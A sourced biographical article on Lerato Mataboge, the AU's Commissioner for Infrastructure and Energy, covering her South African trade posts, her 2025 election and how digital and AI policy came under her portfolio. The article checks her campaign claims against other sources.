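# Lerato Mataboge's career in South Africa's public service and at the African Union

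## Education and posts in South Africa's government, to 2024

Lerato Dorothy Mataboge is a South African trade official who has been the African Union's Commissioner for Infrastructure and Energy since March 2025. The African Union (AU) is the organisation of African states, with headquarters in Addis Ababa. Its secretariat, the AU Commission, runs its daily work under a chairperson, a deputy chairperson and six commissioners. Each commissioner answers to the chairperson for one portfolio. The AU's foreign ministers elect the commissioners, and its heads of state and government appoint them. The term is four years, according to the *Mappable Search of Tutu Fellows*, the African Leadership Institute's directory of people who have held its leadership fellowship.

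Before that she worked for the South African government, mostly at the Department of Trade and Industry (the dti), which became the Department of Trade, Industry and Competition (the dtic) in 2019. The fullest account of those years is her 2024 campaign profile, *My Vision for the Infrastructure and Energy Commission*, which lists her posts, often without dates, and makes large claims about what she achieved in them. Other sources confirm the main posts but offer much less support for the claimed results.

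### Education

Mataboge earned a BA in law and international relations and then an honours degree in international relations, both at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg (in South Africa, honours is a separate degree taken after the bachelor's). She also has a master's in international political economy from the University of Warwick in Britain, with a focus on trade and global finance. She gives her thesis title as "A Critical Analysis of Proposals to Reform the Global Financial Architecture". The African Leadership Institute says she was a Chevening Scholar, and this British government award probably paid for her studies at Warwick. Her published biographies don't give dates for any of the three degrees.

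Mataboge's formal training is in trade and finance. She learned about infrastructure later, through her jobs and an executive course at the Harvard Kennedy School called "Infrastructure in a Market Economy". In 2010 she held the Archbishop Tutu Leadership Fellowship, which the African Leadership Institute runs with Oxford University for 20 to 25 people a year from across Africa.

The campaign profile credits Mataboge with more than 23 years in trade and investment policy, which would put her first job around 2001, but the earliest post it lists began around 2007.

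### Washington and the AGOA claim

That post was Minister (Economic) at South Africa's embassy in Washington, a diplomatic rank below ambassador, not a cabinet post. Her term ended in June 2011. The African Leadership Institute says it lasted four years. Mataboge describes the work as managing relations with Congress and the administration on African economic matters, contributing ideas to the group of African ambassadors, and helping American investors enter South Africa.

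Much of this concerned the African Growth and Opportunity Act (AGOA), a US law of 2000. It lets eligible countries in sub-Saharan Africa sell most goods to the United States duty-free, without opening their own markets in return. The benefits lapse unless Congress renews them, and the president decides each year which countries qualify. Mataboge calls herself "pivotal in advocating for and securing the extension, retention and expansion" of the act during a global economic crisis.

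This can be checked against the Congressional Research Service's *African Growth and Opportunity Act (AGOA)* (2026), which lists every law that has amended the act. These are the amendments nearest to her time in Washington. The "fabric rule" lets clothing makers in poorer AGOA countries use cloth from anywhere and still pay no duty.

| Date | What Congress did | Mataboge's Washington term |
|---|---|---|
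| July 2004 | Extended AGOA to September 2015 | Not yet begun |
| December 2006 | Extended the fabric rule to September 2012 | Not yet begun |
| October 2008 | Made technical corrections and ordered studies of textile production in AGOA countries | Under way |
| August 2012 | Extended the fabric rule to September 2015 and made South Sudan a potential beneficiary | Over for 14 months |
| June 2015 | Extended AGOA to September 2025 | Over for four years |

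The act was not extended during her term and did not need to be, since the 2004 law had already extended it to 2015. "Retention" is harder to test, but the best-documented threat to South Africa's own place in the scheme came later. The Department of Trade and Industry's *Annual Report 2016/17* (2017) describes an effort in February 2016 to keep the country in.

It is more plausible that she advocated for an extension than that she secured one. In October 2009, de Bruyn's *SA wants African Growth and Opportunity Act extended* (2009) reported that South Africa had proposed a longer extension so that more countries could invest in the capacity to use the Act. Taking such a proposal to Congress would naturally have been part of her job, and this groundwork may have helped the renewals of 2012 and 2015. Other people represented South Africa in the final effort, though. According to the state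 news agency's *SA delegation in US for AGOA talks* (SAnews, 2015), a special envoy, Faizel Ismail, led the South African delegation in Washington in April 2015. The trade minister, Rob Davies, joined him there. Davies's *Update on AGOA negotiations* recounts that American lobbies made South Africa's eligibility depend on settling disputes over poultry, pork and beef, and that talks in Paris that June produced an import quota of 65,000 tonnes a year. These dates are inconsistent with her claim to have secured an extension while in Washington.

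### Chief Director for Africa and the North-South Corridor

Her next post was most likely Chief Director for Africa at the dti, though no source gives the date of her appointment. A chief director ranks one step below a Deputy Director-General, who heads a branch. Mataboge writes that she negotiated better market access for South African firms and coordinated the economic side of South Africa's bi-national commissions, which are standing ministerial meetings with individual African countries. She also worked on the Inga hydroelectric project in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and the Lesotho Highlands Project, which supplies South Africa with water.

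Most of her infrastructure experience before the AU came through the Presidential Infrastructure Championing Initiative (PICI). A road or railway that crosses several borders needs several governments to act at once, and a ministry in one country has little influence over its neighbours. Under PICI, African presidents each sponsor one project and use their standing to clear obstacles. The Parliamentary Monitoring Group's *The Presidential Infrastructure Championing Initiative (PICI) including the North South Corridor* (2012), a government presentation from that February, describes the committee in charge, which had eight heads of state and government, was chaired by South Africa and first met in January 2011. Egypt had no project, while Nigeria championed a gas pipeline to Algeria, Rwanda championed broadband links, and the Republic of Congo championed a bridge between Brazzaville and Kinshasa.

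South Africa's project was the North-South Corridor, a network of roads and railways between the ports of Durban and Dar es Salaam that passes through seven countries besides South Africa. According to the same presentation, inspectors assessed 8,600 km of road in November 2010 and found 2,403 km in good order, 5,156 km that would need upgrading or rehabilitation within two to five years, and 1,041 km that needed it immediately. Rail carried only 5% of the cargo. Donors and development banks had pledged US$1.2 billion but had not paid it out four years later. The presenter, who had worked on PICI since September 2010, called the field "a minefield of rhetoric, malaise and obfuscation".

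Sources differ on Mataboge's role in this:

- Mataboge gives two versions in one document. In her biography she was co-chairperson of South Africa's Presidential Working Group on the corridor from 2012 to 2018. In her policy statement she co-chaired the steering committee of the AU initiative itself for seven years, which would be a bigger job.
- The African Leadership Institute also has her as co-chairperson of the South African group, but from 2011 to 2015.
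- ITU's *Commissioner — H.E. Lerato Dorothy Mataboge*, a biography from the UN's telecommunications agency, makes her sole chairperson of a South African steering committee from 2012 to 2018.

She probably co-chaired the South African group from about 2012, but it is unclear when she left the role. None of these biographies credits the group with a specific stretch of road or railway, so it is hard to judge what her work there achieved.

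PICI as a whole has had mixed results. South Africa's Department of Planning, Monitoring and Evaluation (DPME) published a speech to PICI ministers from about 2025, after Mataboge had moved to the AU. The speaker said the Trans-Sahara Highway was more than 90% complete and a corridor from Abidjan to Lagos had attracted over US$15.6 billion in investment intentions, but acknowledged chronic delays, funding shortfalls and too little private money. The speaker did not name the North-South Corridor among the successes. Mataboge writes that she "resuscitated" PICI in 2024, which suggests it had been inactive for a while.

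Mataboge says she led the Spatial Development Initiatives "for over a decade", with support from the Development Bank of Southern Africa. This South African programme pays for project preparation along cross-border routes such as the Maputo, Walvis Bay and Nacala corridors. Preparation includes the feasibility studies, environmental checks and financial structuring that lenders want to see before they commit money. It costs much less than construction, and projects often stall without it. If she started on her return in 2011, she would have led the programme through every later post up to the early 2020s. This is possible, but her profile is the only source for the claim.

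### Trade Invest Africa

Mataboge then set up and ran Trade Invest Africa, a dti unit for promoting South African trade and investment in the rest of the continent. Sources disagree on when it started. A dti official told MPs it had existed since July 2015, while Cape Business News' *SA remains committed to trade on the continent*, reprinting a state news agency story of February 2018, dates its creation to April 2016. It may have been announced first and staffed later. Mataboge calls herself its founder and chief executive, but the Parliament of South Africa's report of a committee hearing on 28 November 2017 lists her as acting chief executive.

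In *Trade and Industry Dept Budget Vote 2017/18*, Deputy Minister Magwanishe (2017) promised that the unit would help companies with access to capital, markets and contracts, and with other non-financial support. He said that besides promoting exports, South Africa wanted its neighbours to industrialise.

In her campaign profile, Mataboge says that during this period the unit mobilised over US$300 million for rural electrification in Southern Africa "by FY1", presumably its first financial year. She names no project, country or lender, and "mobilised" could cover anything from signed loans to expressions of interest. On either starting date, the first financial year was over by March 2017. Yet in May 2017 Magwanishe was still describing the unit's services mainly in the future tense, and that November Mataboge told MPs that its business case was "fairly new" and asked for time for it "to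 prove its worth". That is an odd request from the head of a unit that had already raised such a sum, though it doesn't rule the figure out. Without a named project or an independent account, the US$300 million should count as a campaign claim.

Mataboge also says that Davies's memoir, *Towards a New Deal* (2021), acknowledges her contribution to African integration. Davies was her minister, so any praise from him would be well informed but hardly independent. She cites no passage from the memoir on the electrification money or on AGOA.

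According to the Parliament of South Africa's account of the November hearing, an MP asked Mataboge why South Africa still sold China raw materials instead of manufactured goods. She replied that China did not allow manufactured products into its market, which is too sweeping a claim. Pressed on why South Africa accepted such terms, she said it had to weigh the consequences of losing so large a trading partner. The committee's chairperson, Mmathulare Coleman, complained that too many bodies dealt with trade and investment, and Mataboge answered that the department was already trying to streamline them.

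### Deputy Director-General

Mataboge became Deputy Director-General in late 2017 or the first half of 2018. At that November hearing the dti's export branch still had an acting head, Riaan le Roux. By 26 June 2018 she held the rank alongside her Trade Invest Africa job, according to CNBC Africa's *Understanding SA’s role in developing intra-Africa trade* (2018). The organisation chart in the Department of Trade and Industry's *Annual Report 2017/18* (2018), published that August, shows her in charge of Trade and Investment South Africa. The branch later became Export Development, Promotion and Outward Investments, and she was still running it when the AU elected her. In 2016/17, the year before she took over, the export programme accounted for about R455 million of the dti's R10.3 billion in spending.

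In August 2018 Mataboge addressed South Africa's export councils, industry bodies that work with the department to help member firms enter foreign markets through trade fairs and selling missions. tralac's *Exports councils are key drivers for South African economic transformation* contains the speech. She wanted the councils to work in clusters, and she wanted government and industry to decide together which markets to prioritise and what help each firm needed. The benchmark was the National Development Plan's target of 6% export growth a year. She also raised the idea of a National Export Act to bring the scattered rules and roles into one law.

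Four years later she spoke to small businesses. Burger (2022), in *SMME export development and promotion support part of industrialisation, competitiveness*, reported her argument that South Africa could not widen its industrial base without exporting, and that firms spread their risk by selling in several markets. Entrepreneurs could get free training in negotiation, logistics and foreign product standards, as well as help with choosing a market and writing a marketing plan. Those who finished the course received a "Global Exporter Passport" to show they were ready to export. In both speeches the state's role is to coach and organise exporters. Tariffs and treaties hardly come up, which fits a branch whose work was promotion.

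That bears on her claim to have been one of the lead contributors to the inception of the African Continental Free Trade Area (AfCFTA), the agreement to lower trade barriers between African countries. African governments opened the negotiations in June 2015 and launched the agreement in March 2018. The dti had a separate division for international trade, with its own Deputy Director-General. ITU describes her role more narrowly, saying she led the "commercial aspects" of South Africa's engagement in the AfCFTA negotiations and in groupings such as BRICS and the G20, which fits her posts better. She certainly advocated for the agreement. In December 2020, on the eve of an AU summit about it, she gave a TEDx talk, *Why Intra Africa Trade Matters*, in which she presented trade among African countries as a way to recover from the pandemic.

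From May 2018 she was also a non-executive director of the Export Credit Insurance Corporation and sat on its finance and investment committee. The corporation insures export contracts, and related loans and investments, on behalf of the South African government, so that banks will lend to projects they would otherwise think too risky. Mataboge says that she was "instrumental" in directing its support to projects including Mozambique's liquefied natural gas development, railways in Ghana and Zimborders, the consortium that rebuilt the Zimbabwean side of the Beitbridge border crossing on the North-South Corridor. Boards and committees make such decisions jointly, so her own contribution cannot be isolated. The seat involved her in financing large African projects for some six years before she ran for the AU post.

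## Nomination and election to the African Union Commission, 2024 to 2025

All eight leadership posts at the AU Commission came up for election in February 2025, and South Africa nominated Mataboge for the infrastructure and energy post. There were few candidates, and she won easily. The AU's rules on region and gender guaranteed one place for a woman from Southern Africa and excluded another South African who had scored higher in the screening.

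### How the AU chooses a commissioner

Candidates can't apply to the AU directly. On its 2025 election page, the African Union describes a procedure with five steps:

1. A member state picks one of its nationals, who submits a CV and a statement of plans.
2. The state's region agrees on a list of candidates. The AU groups its members into five regions (Central, Eastern, Northern, Southern and Western), and each decides for itself how to choose. Its longest-serving ambassador in Addis Ababa delivers the list by hand.
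3. A Panel of Eminent Africans, with the help of a consultancy, assesses the candidates against a job profile and decides who goes through.
4. The foreign ministers in the Executive Council vote by secret ballot, post by post, until one candidate has two thirds of the votes. If there are only two candidates and neither gets there in three ballots, the weaker one withdraws and the other must win two thirds alone. If that fails too, the election is off for the time being.
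5. The heads of state and government in the Assembly appoint the winners.

The panel should have had one member from each region, but it had only four because the Northern states could not agree on a member. The Southern member, Nozipho Mxakato-Diseko, was a South African ambassador.

It is not entirely clear whether the ministers or the Assembly appoint commissioners. The African Union's original *Rules of Procedure of the Assembly and the Executive Council* had the ministers elect commissioners and the Assembly appoint them. In 2021 the ministers did both, according to the African Union's *Decision on the Election and Appointment of Six (6) Commissioners*. The 2025 election page gives both versions. Mataboge said after the vote that her election still needed the leaders' endorsement, according to APA News' *New AU commissioners await endorsement by leaders*. In practice, the ministers'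 vote is probably decisive.

### What the quotas meant for a woman from Southern Africa

The Commission's original Statutes, in the same rulebook, provided for eight commissioners. The chairperson's and deputy chairperson's regions got one each, and the other three regions got two each. At least one Commission member from every region had to be a woman. In November 2018 the African Union decided to cut the number of commissioners to six, starting in 2021. The Assembly adopted revised Statutes in the *Decision on the Draft Rules of Procedures of the Assembly*.

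In 2025 the chair was reserved for the Eastern region and the deputy chair for the Northern. A region that holds either post does not also get commissioners, so only candidates from the Central, Southern and Western regions could become commissioners. Each of these regions was entitled to one man and one woman.

This both helped and hurt Mataboge's chances. Her region kept its two posts, now a third of the total instead of a quarter, and she faced no competition from the East or North. The lack of Northern competition mattered for the infrastructure and energy post, whose outgoing commissioner came from Egypt, in the Northern region. One Southern place was also reserved for a woman. But the original rule had required at least one woman, so the South could have sent two. In 2025 it could send only one, and Mataboge could not have been elected if another Southern woman had won a different post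 first.

### Nomination and rivals

The African Union (2024) called for candidates on 24 May 2024 and gave the regions until 6 August to submit their lists. South Africa therefore probably nominated Mataboge in June or July 2024, though the government does not seem to have announced the date. It also nominated a male candidate, Molapo Qhobela, for the education, science, technology and innovation post.

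Augé (2025) counts 35 applications for the six posts, down from 89 in 2021, in *Nouvelle commission de l'Union africaine de Mahamoud Ali Youssouf*, a briefing for the French think tank Ifri. His figures come from an unpublished AU ranking. Of the applicants, 22 scored below the 70% needed to continue, one withdrew for health reasons and one failed at the oral stage, which left 11. The Institute for Security Studies in South Africa gives the same figures for applicants and early failures in its *Overview of the AU leadership elections*.

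Passing this screening is better evidence of Mataboge's suitability than anything in her own profile, since most applicants failed. Her score is not public, but it must have been between 70% and about 90%, because Qhobela, with 91%, was the only finalist to score above 90%.

Augé counts two candidates for infrastructure and energy but doesn't name Mataboge's rival. The AU's election page has CVs and vision statements only for the candidates for chairperson and deputy chairperson. Augé's counts for the individual posts add up to 13, the total before the last two candidates dropped out, so Mataboge's rival may have been one of them. Without a published list of candidates, her claim to be the youngest can't be checked.

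### Her programme

In her campaign profile, Mataboge organised her plans around the "three Ds" of diversification, digitisation and decarbonisation. Her main complaint was that Africa's roads and railways still follow a colonial pattern, running from mines to ports, so neighbouring countries are poorly connected and trade little with each other. She wanted cross-border corridors instead, with special attention to landlocked countries. She also said that around 600 million Africans lacked electricity.

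Her most ambitious target was to raise infrastructure spending from US$77 billion a year to at least US$150 billion. She gave no deadline and no source for the US$77 billion figure. The money was to come from governments, private companies and foreign investors, with African investors in the lead, through a partnership she called "Africa Inc."

A commissioner could contribute very little of the extra US$73 billion directly. According to Augé, the AU still depends mostly on donors. She could offer the AU's ability to bring governments, lenders and builders together. That would help if projects were failing mainly for lack of coordination, but much less if lenders doubted they would be repaid.

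Several of her other promises were more specific:

- Rail would have priority. She wanted common policies to link national networks, faster work on the AU's planned high-speed railway, and African factories to make the components.
- A central portal would list energy, digital and infrastructure projects, so that financiers and contractors could find them.
- The AU would get a renewable energy masterplan and an "ICT policy of the future", meaning a new policy for information and communications technology.
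- Digital inclusion would go through the existing Digital Transformation Strategy, the AU's plan for digital development from 2020 to 2030. She also named the high cost of digital services as an obstacle to growth.
- Within the AU, she would cut red tape and duplicate compliance checks.

In her profile, Mataboge gave far more attention to rail and electricity than to artificial intelligence. She mentioned AI once, listing it with biotechnologies and digitisation among the new technologies to which she would ensure "credible responses". She did not explain what these responses would be, and the rest of the sentence is about African minerals as inputs for new technologies. She proposed no AI project, regulation or budget, and did not mention the AU's Continental AI Strategy, endorsed in July 2024, although she may have written the profile before then.

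### The vote of 12 February 2025

Six of the AU's 55 members were under sanctions and could not vote, so a candidate needed 33 of the remaining 49 votes to win. The African Union's press release, *H.E. Mahmoud Ali Youssouf, H.E. Ambassador Selma Malika Haddadi, and 4 Commissioners* (2025), gives the official results but no vote counts for the commissioners. Mataboge probably received 41 votes. This unofficial figure appears in Augé and in Nyambura's *AUC elections* (2025), published in the Kenyan newspaper *The Standard* the day after the vote.

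| Post | Result on 12 February | Region | Votes according to Augé |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture, rural development, blue economy and environment | Moses Vilakati (Eswatini) | Southern | 36 |
| Health, humanitarian affairs and social development | Amma Twum-Amoah (Ghana) | Western | 45 |
| Infrastructure and energy | Lerato Mataboge (South Africa) | Southern | 41 |
| Political affairs, peace and security | Bankole Adeoye (Nigeria), re-elected | Western | 37 |
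| Economic development, trade, tourism, industry and minerals | Postponed | – | – |
| Education, science, technology and innovation | Postponed | – | – |

Some press reports were wrong about the other posts. APA News reported that Qhobela had won the education post, but the AU postponed that election. Hailu (2025), in *Implications of the AU Commission leadership elections for the AU’s standing*, an article for the think tank Amani Africa, attributes the postponement to the gender rule. Vilakati, a man, had won the agriculture post, so the South's second commissioner had to be a woman. This eliminated Qhobela, the highest-scoring candidate for any of the six posts. None of the seven candidates for the economic post had reached 70%.

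In July 2025 ministers elected candidates from the Central region to both remaining posts. Francisca Tatchouop Belobe of Equatorial Guinea won the economic portfolio and Gaspard Banyankimbona of Burundi won education (African Union, 2025). Each of the three eligible regions then had one woman and one man.

Because of the gender rule, Mataboge did not have to compete with men from the Southern region for the infrastructure post, but a candidate from the Central or Western region could still have won it. She received eight more votes than she needed.

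The order of the votes could have hurt Mataboge's chances, but Hailu makes two statements about it that are hard to reconcile. Hailu writes that the ministers voted on the posts in alphabetical order, which in English puts health before infrastructure. A Southern candidate was also running for health, and if that candidate was a woman, her victory would have ruled Mataboge out. But Hailu also writes that the South had already filled both its places by the time of the health vote, in which case the infrastructure vote must have come first.

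### From the election to the oath

The next day, South Africa's foreign ministry (DIRCO) called her election "historic" in *South Africa congratulates Ms Mataboge on her election to the AU Commission* (2025). In the statement, the foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, said he expected her to advance infrastructure and energy security across the continent.

Parks Tau, the trade minister and her boss at the dtic, went further in the South African Government's *Minister Parks Tau commends Mataboge on her Election as African Union Commissioner*. He welcomed the result as progress for women in leadership and said that colonial-era transport routes would become modern development corridors "under her leadership". That is more than a commissioner can deliver. Under the original Statutes, commissioners carry out AU decisions in their portfolio, but they cannot make a government build a railway. They also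 may not take instructions from any government, including the one that nominated them.

Before moving to Addis Ababa, Mataboge gave an interview to ChinAfrica, a Chinese state-run magazine, which published edited excerpts as *Towards a Connected Continent* on 22 April 2025. She repeated the three objectives of her campaign: Africa's "industrial renaissance", its transformation, and a more capable AU. She also repeated her criticism of colonial infrastructure planning.

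The new material was about China, whose partnership with Africa she called "critical". She thought Chinese solar technology would be particularly useful in rural areas, where communities live too far apart for large grids to work. She also wanted to review the relationship to see what Africa could learn and do better. This was mild criticism at most, as one would expect in such a magazine. The published excerpts contain nothing on digital policy or AI.

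She took the oath on 13 March 2025. According to *Her Excellency Lerato Dorothy Mataboge Takes Oath As African Union Commissioner* (2025), an AU statement reprinted by allAfrica, she named three priorities that day: electricity for everyone, a strong position for Africa in digital transformation, and better road, air and rail links between member states. Digital policy was more prominent than in the ChinAfrica interview, although the statement doesn't mention AI.

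Her four-year term should end in early 2029. She may stand for one more, but her chance to do so depends partly on who leads the Commission. The posts of chairperson and deputy chairperson rotate among the regions in English alphabetical order. The Central and Eastern regions held them after the 2021 election, and the Eastern and Northern regions have held them since 2025. If the rotation continues in 2029 under the same rules, the deputy chair will go to the Southern region, and no Southern candidate, including Mataboge, will be able to run for commissioner. She could run again if the current chairperson and deputy chairperson both win second terms.

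## How digital policy came under the infrastructure and energy portfolio

Besides roads, railways and electricity, Mataboge is responsible for telecommunications, internet policy, cybersecurity and much of the AU's work on artificial intelligence. Her title, Commissioner for Infrastructure and Energy, does not include the digital areas and has not changed since 2025. Her department's African Union web page, *Département des infrastructures et de l’énergie (DIE)*, had entries up to May 2026 and still listed her under that title.

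The AU originally split digital policy between two commissioners. The infrastructure side had apparently taken the lead by 2008, and the 2018 reform did not reverse this.

### Two departments, one subject

Under Article 12 of the African Union Commission's original Statutes, the infrastructure and energy portfolio covers "Energy, Transport, Communications, Infrastructure and Tourism". "Information Technology Communication" comes under human resources, science and technology, together with education and youth. The Statutes don't define "Communications" or "Information Technology Communication". One plausible reading is that the infrastructure commissioner would deal with telephone lines and the post, and the science commissioner with computers and the people who use them. On that reading, the internet would span both portfolios because it needs both lines and computers.

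In July 2003 the Executive Council approved a structure for the new Commission that already gave two departments overlapping responsibilities for information and communications technology (ICT). According to the African Union's *Rapport de la 3e session ordinaire du Conseil exécutif* (2003), the infrastructure department was to harmonise policy on telecommunications, post and ICT and encourage networks between countries. The science department was to help bring Africa into the "information society", train young programmers and promote the use of ICT in economic and cultural life.

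Neither department had a digital division or many people working on digital policy. The infrastructure and energy department had 14 posts, including one senior officer for communications in a division that also handled transport and tourism. The science department had 12, including a senior officer who covered ICT along with the rest of science and technology, and one junior ICT specialist.

### How the infrastructure side took the lead

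In January 2006 the Executive Council asked the Commission to bring Africa's ICT ministers together to follow up on a UN summit on the information society. The ministers met in Cairo that April. The African Union's *Report of the Conference for the Ministers Responsible for Communication* (2006) names Najia Essayed, the commissioner for human resources, science and technology, as the Commission's speaker. The ministers thought the proposed structure for their conference neglected telecommunications, so they called it the conference on "Communication and Information Technologies" to make sure it covered telecommunications too.

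When the telecommunications and posts ministers met again in May 2008, Elham Ibrahim of Egypt presented the Commission's plans for closing the digital divide, according to the African Union's *Report on the Conference of Ministers of Telecommunications and Posts* (2008). She had become Commissioner for Infrastructure and Energy that February under the *Decision on Appointment of AU Commissioners*.

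The lead therefore seems to have passed to infrastructure between the two meetings, but it is unclear which decision, if any, transferred it. The change of speaker is weak evidence on its own, especially as much of the 2008 agenda concerned telecommunications rules and postal services, which had always been infrastructure matters. The science department also kept a seat on the conference's steering committee, where infrastructure had one too.

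The evidence from later years is firmer. In February 2009 the heads of state reorganised the AU's specialised technical committees, which are standing committees of ministers. The AU's *Decision on the Specialised Technical Committees (STCs)* lists one for communication and ICT, separate from the committees for transport and energy and for education and science. The AU's 2011 *Decision on the Specialized Technical Committees* approved the committees' activities in principle and had most of them meet every two years.

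The ICT committee did not hold its first session until August 2015. African Manager (2015) reported that the committee combined the work of the infrastructure department with that of the AU's information and communication directorate, which deals with the media. The report did not mention the science department. By then, the infrastructure department seems to have been the ICT ministers' regular partner in the Commission.

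The 2018 reform cut the African Union's portfolios from eight to six by merging political affairs with peace and security, and economic affairs with trade and industry. These mergers do not explain how digital policy came under infrastructure and energy. The African Union's *11th AU Extraordinary Summit* (2018), a summary of the decisions, lists "Infrastructure and Energy" under its old name, alongside a separate portfolio for education, science, technology and innovation. A reader who knew only the new titles would probably look for digital policy under the second. Tourism later left infrastructure and now appears in the title of the economic portfolio.

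These are the decisions behind each step, as far as they can be identified. The last decision's number comes from the African Union's *Décision sur la réforme institutionnelle* (2018).

| Date | Step | AU decision |
|---|---|---|
| July 2003 | Both departments receive ICT tasks and staff | EX.CL/Dec.34(III) and Assembly/AU/Dec.22(II) |
| January 2006 | The Executive Council calls a conference of ICT ministers | EX.CL/Dec.238(VIII) |
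| 2006 to 2008 | The infrastructure commissioner replaces the science commissioner as the Commission's speaker there | Not identified |
| February 2009 | A standing ministerial committee for communication and ICT | Assembly/AU/Dec.227(XII) |
| By 2023 | An Information Society Division in the infrastructure department | Not identified |
| November 2018, in effect from 2021 | Six portfolios, with infrastructure and energy unchanged in name | Ext/Assembly/AU/Dec.1(XI) |

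### The department Mataboge inherited

Her predecessor, Amani Abou-Zeid of Egypt, held the post from 2017 to 2025. In its statement on Mataboge's oath, reprinted by allAfrica, the AU credits Abou-Zeid's tenure with the launch of a single African air transport market, the establishment of a single electricity market, and the implementation of the Digital Transformation Strategy. The strategy runs until 2030, so "implementation" can only mean that work was under way.

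The same statement describes a department with three divisions, for energy, information society, and transport and mobility. A separate unit coordinates the Programme for Infrastructure Development in Africa (PIDA), the AU's list of priority cross-border projects. PIDA has held PIDA Week, a gathering of officials and investors, since 2015. PIDA is a different scheme from PICI, the presidential initiative Mataboge worked on in South Africa.

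The portfolio also includes the African Energy Commission (AFREC), which describes itself as the AU's specialised energy agency. African leaders decided to create it in July 2001, before the AU replaced the Organisation of African Unity. The AU's *Decision on the Structures of AU Specialised Office* later gave it a new staffing structure.

Digital policy is the job of the Information Society Division. An advertisement for its head, Great Rwanda Jobs' *Head of Division Information Society* (2023), sets out a very wide range of duties:

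- telecommunications, radio spectrum, broadcasting technology, postal services and internet domain names
- cybersecurity and the protection of personal data
- the use of ICT in schools, health care, farming, trade and government
- preparing the meetings of the ICT ministers' committee

The third item is close to what the science department was supposed to do in 2003, so the infrastructure department had by then taken over much of the other half of the subject. The advertisement does not mention AI. It lists six direct reports for the head and nobody below them, so on paper the division has seven people for a union of 55 countries. Consultants and staff on loan may add to that, but the division would still need a lot of outside help with work as technical as testing AI systems.

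### What the commissioner can decide

MyJobMag carries the AU's job description for the post. It dates from the previous election, since Development Diaries' *Apply* (2020) advertised the same duties with an application deadline of 4 September 2020. The AU may have revised it for 2025.

Under this description, the commissioner sets the portfolio's goals and annual targets, supervises its director, negotiates with donors and raises money. On digital policy, she is to speed up "digital transformation programmes" so that Africa can adopt and benefit from emerging technologies. She also promotes .africa, the continent's internet domain, and leads the AU's flagship project on cybersecurity.

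The required qualifications fit these duties poorly. The AU asked for a master's degree in a subject to do with building or land, such as engineering, architecture, urban planning or real estate. Its list of subjects included neither computing nor international political economy, which Mataboge studied. Either the AU changed the requirement for 2025 or the panel that screened her applied it loosely.

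Mataboge has less control over a digital policy as it moves through the AU. The committee stages below follow the rules of the ICT ministers' committee, the *Règlement intérieur du Comité technique spécialisé de l’Union africaine sur la Communication*.

1. The Information Society Division prepares a draft. Mataboge can set its priorities and find partners to pay for the work.
2. The Commission convenes the ministers, draws up a provisional agenda with the committee's five elected officers and sends out the papers at least 30 days in advance.
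3. The ministers approve the text by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds majority. They normally meet every two years. Mataboge has no vote and cannot call an extraordinary session on her own authority.
4. The text goes to the Executive Council or the Assembly.
5. Each government decides what to do about it at home, unless the AU has made the text binding.

Preparing drafts and agendas gives Mataboge influence, because ministers who meet for a few days every two years have little time to write policy. But she cannot adopt a continental policy or regulate a company. Her job description also includes leading the "ratification" of infrastructure policies, which in practice means persuading governments to ratify them, since only governments can.

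### The digital texts

The African Union's Assembly can make binding rules. Under its original rules of procedure, regulations apply in every member state, while directives bind states to an objective but let them choose how to meet it. Recommendations, declarations and resolutions are not binding. The three main digital texts that Mataboge inherited are strategies or policy frameworks, so they are almost certainly non-binding.

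| Text | Endorsed | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Transformation Strategy | February 2020 | A single African digital market by 2030 |
| Data Policy Framework | February 2022 | Compatible national rules on data |
| Continental AI Strategy | July 2024 | A common approach to developing and governing AI |

The Digital Transformation Strategy aims for everyone in Africa to have an internet connection of at least six megabits per second by 2030, at no more than one US cent per megabyte, on a device made in Africa and costing no more than US$100. Much of this depends on phone companies, manufacturers and national regulators, over which the AU has no direct power. According to MyJoyOnline, the ICT ministers planned in November 2023 to ask the next AU summit to make the strategy a flagship project of Agenda 2063, the AU's long-term development plan. Flagship status would raise the strategy's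 political standing but would not make it law.

The Data Policy Framework is meant to make national data rules more alike and so create what the African Union (AU) calls a shared data space. A company working in several countries would then face fewer conflicting rules on what data it may store, share or move across a border. The framework probably reached the Executive Council with the other ministerial reports of February 2022. In its *Decision on the Reports of the Specialized Technical Committees*, the Council stressed that the measures it was approving should have no financial, legal or structural implications for the AU. Taken literally, this condition meant that the Commission had to promote the measures without extra money or staff.

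One older text in the digital brief is the AU's convention on cybersecurity and personal data protection, a treaty that binds the states that ratify it. Governments were slow to ratify, and in January 2016 the AU Executive Council's *Decision on the Specialised Technical Committees* asked the Commission to speed up signatures and ratifications. The convention came into force only in 2023, nine years after its adoption, which is a discouraging precedent for a binding African agreement on AI.

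The Continental AI Strategy went through the ICT ministers, as was usual. They had set up a working group on AI in October 2019 and approved the strategy at an extraordinary session in June 2024. The Executive Council endorsed it the following month, eight months before Mataboge took her oath, so she can claim credit only for carrying it out.

Most of the strategy is about using AI for development, with more data, computing power, skills and investment. Minimising risk is one of its five focus areas. Governments are to:

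- write national AI strategies and set up bodies to oversee AI
- apply existing laws, such as those on data protection and consumer rights, and amend them where they fall short
- assess AI systems for harm to people's rights
- adopt technical standards for safety and security

Governments face no penalty for ignoring these requests. Carrying them out also requires regulators who can examine an AI system, which many countries lack.

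### AI work elsewhere in the AU

Mataboge oversees only part of the AU's work on AI. University research and schooling belong to the commissioner for education, science, technology and innovation, so the strategy's plans for AI skills need that department's help. The boundary is not obvious, since new technology could fall under either portfolio.

Military uses of AI are mainly the responsibility of the Peace and Security Council, the 15-country body that handles conflicts, and the commissioner for political affairs, peace and security. The council held a session on AI in June 2024, the same month as the ICT ministers' meeting.

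The development agency AUDA-NEPAD is the most likely source of overlap. According to the African Union, the 2018 reform tasked it with carrying out priority projects and advising member states. The Commission, by contrast, prepares policy for governments to adopt. This distinction is hard to maintain for AI. AUDA-NEPAD published its own draft proposals for AI regulation in February 2024, five months before the Executive Council endorsed the infrastructure department's strategy. The commissioner's job description requires her to work with the agency on new programmes, but she has no authority over it.

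## Work as commissioner since March 2025

Since taking office, Mataboge has mainly given speeches, met ministers and executives, and helped prepare policies for African governments to adopt, partly because the job has few powers of its own. There is little public evidence so far that her work has led to infrastructure being built or funded, though 20 months is a short time for a large cross-border project.

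### Speeches in 2025 and the Luanda summit

In September 2025 Mataboge spoke at two international meetings on consecutive days, according to the African Union. The first was a summit between African and Caribbean governments, and the second was an Africa-Europe dialogue on energy transition minerals, the metals used in batteries, solar panels and similar equipment. She had raised the use of African minerals in new technologies during her campaign.

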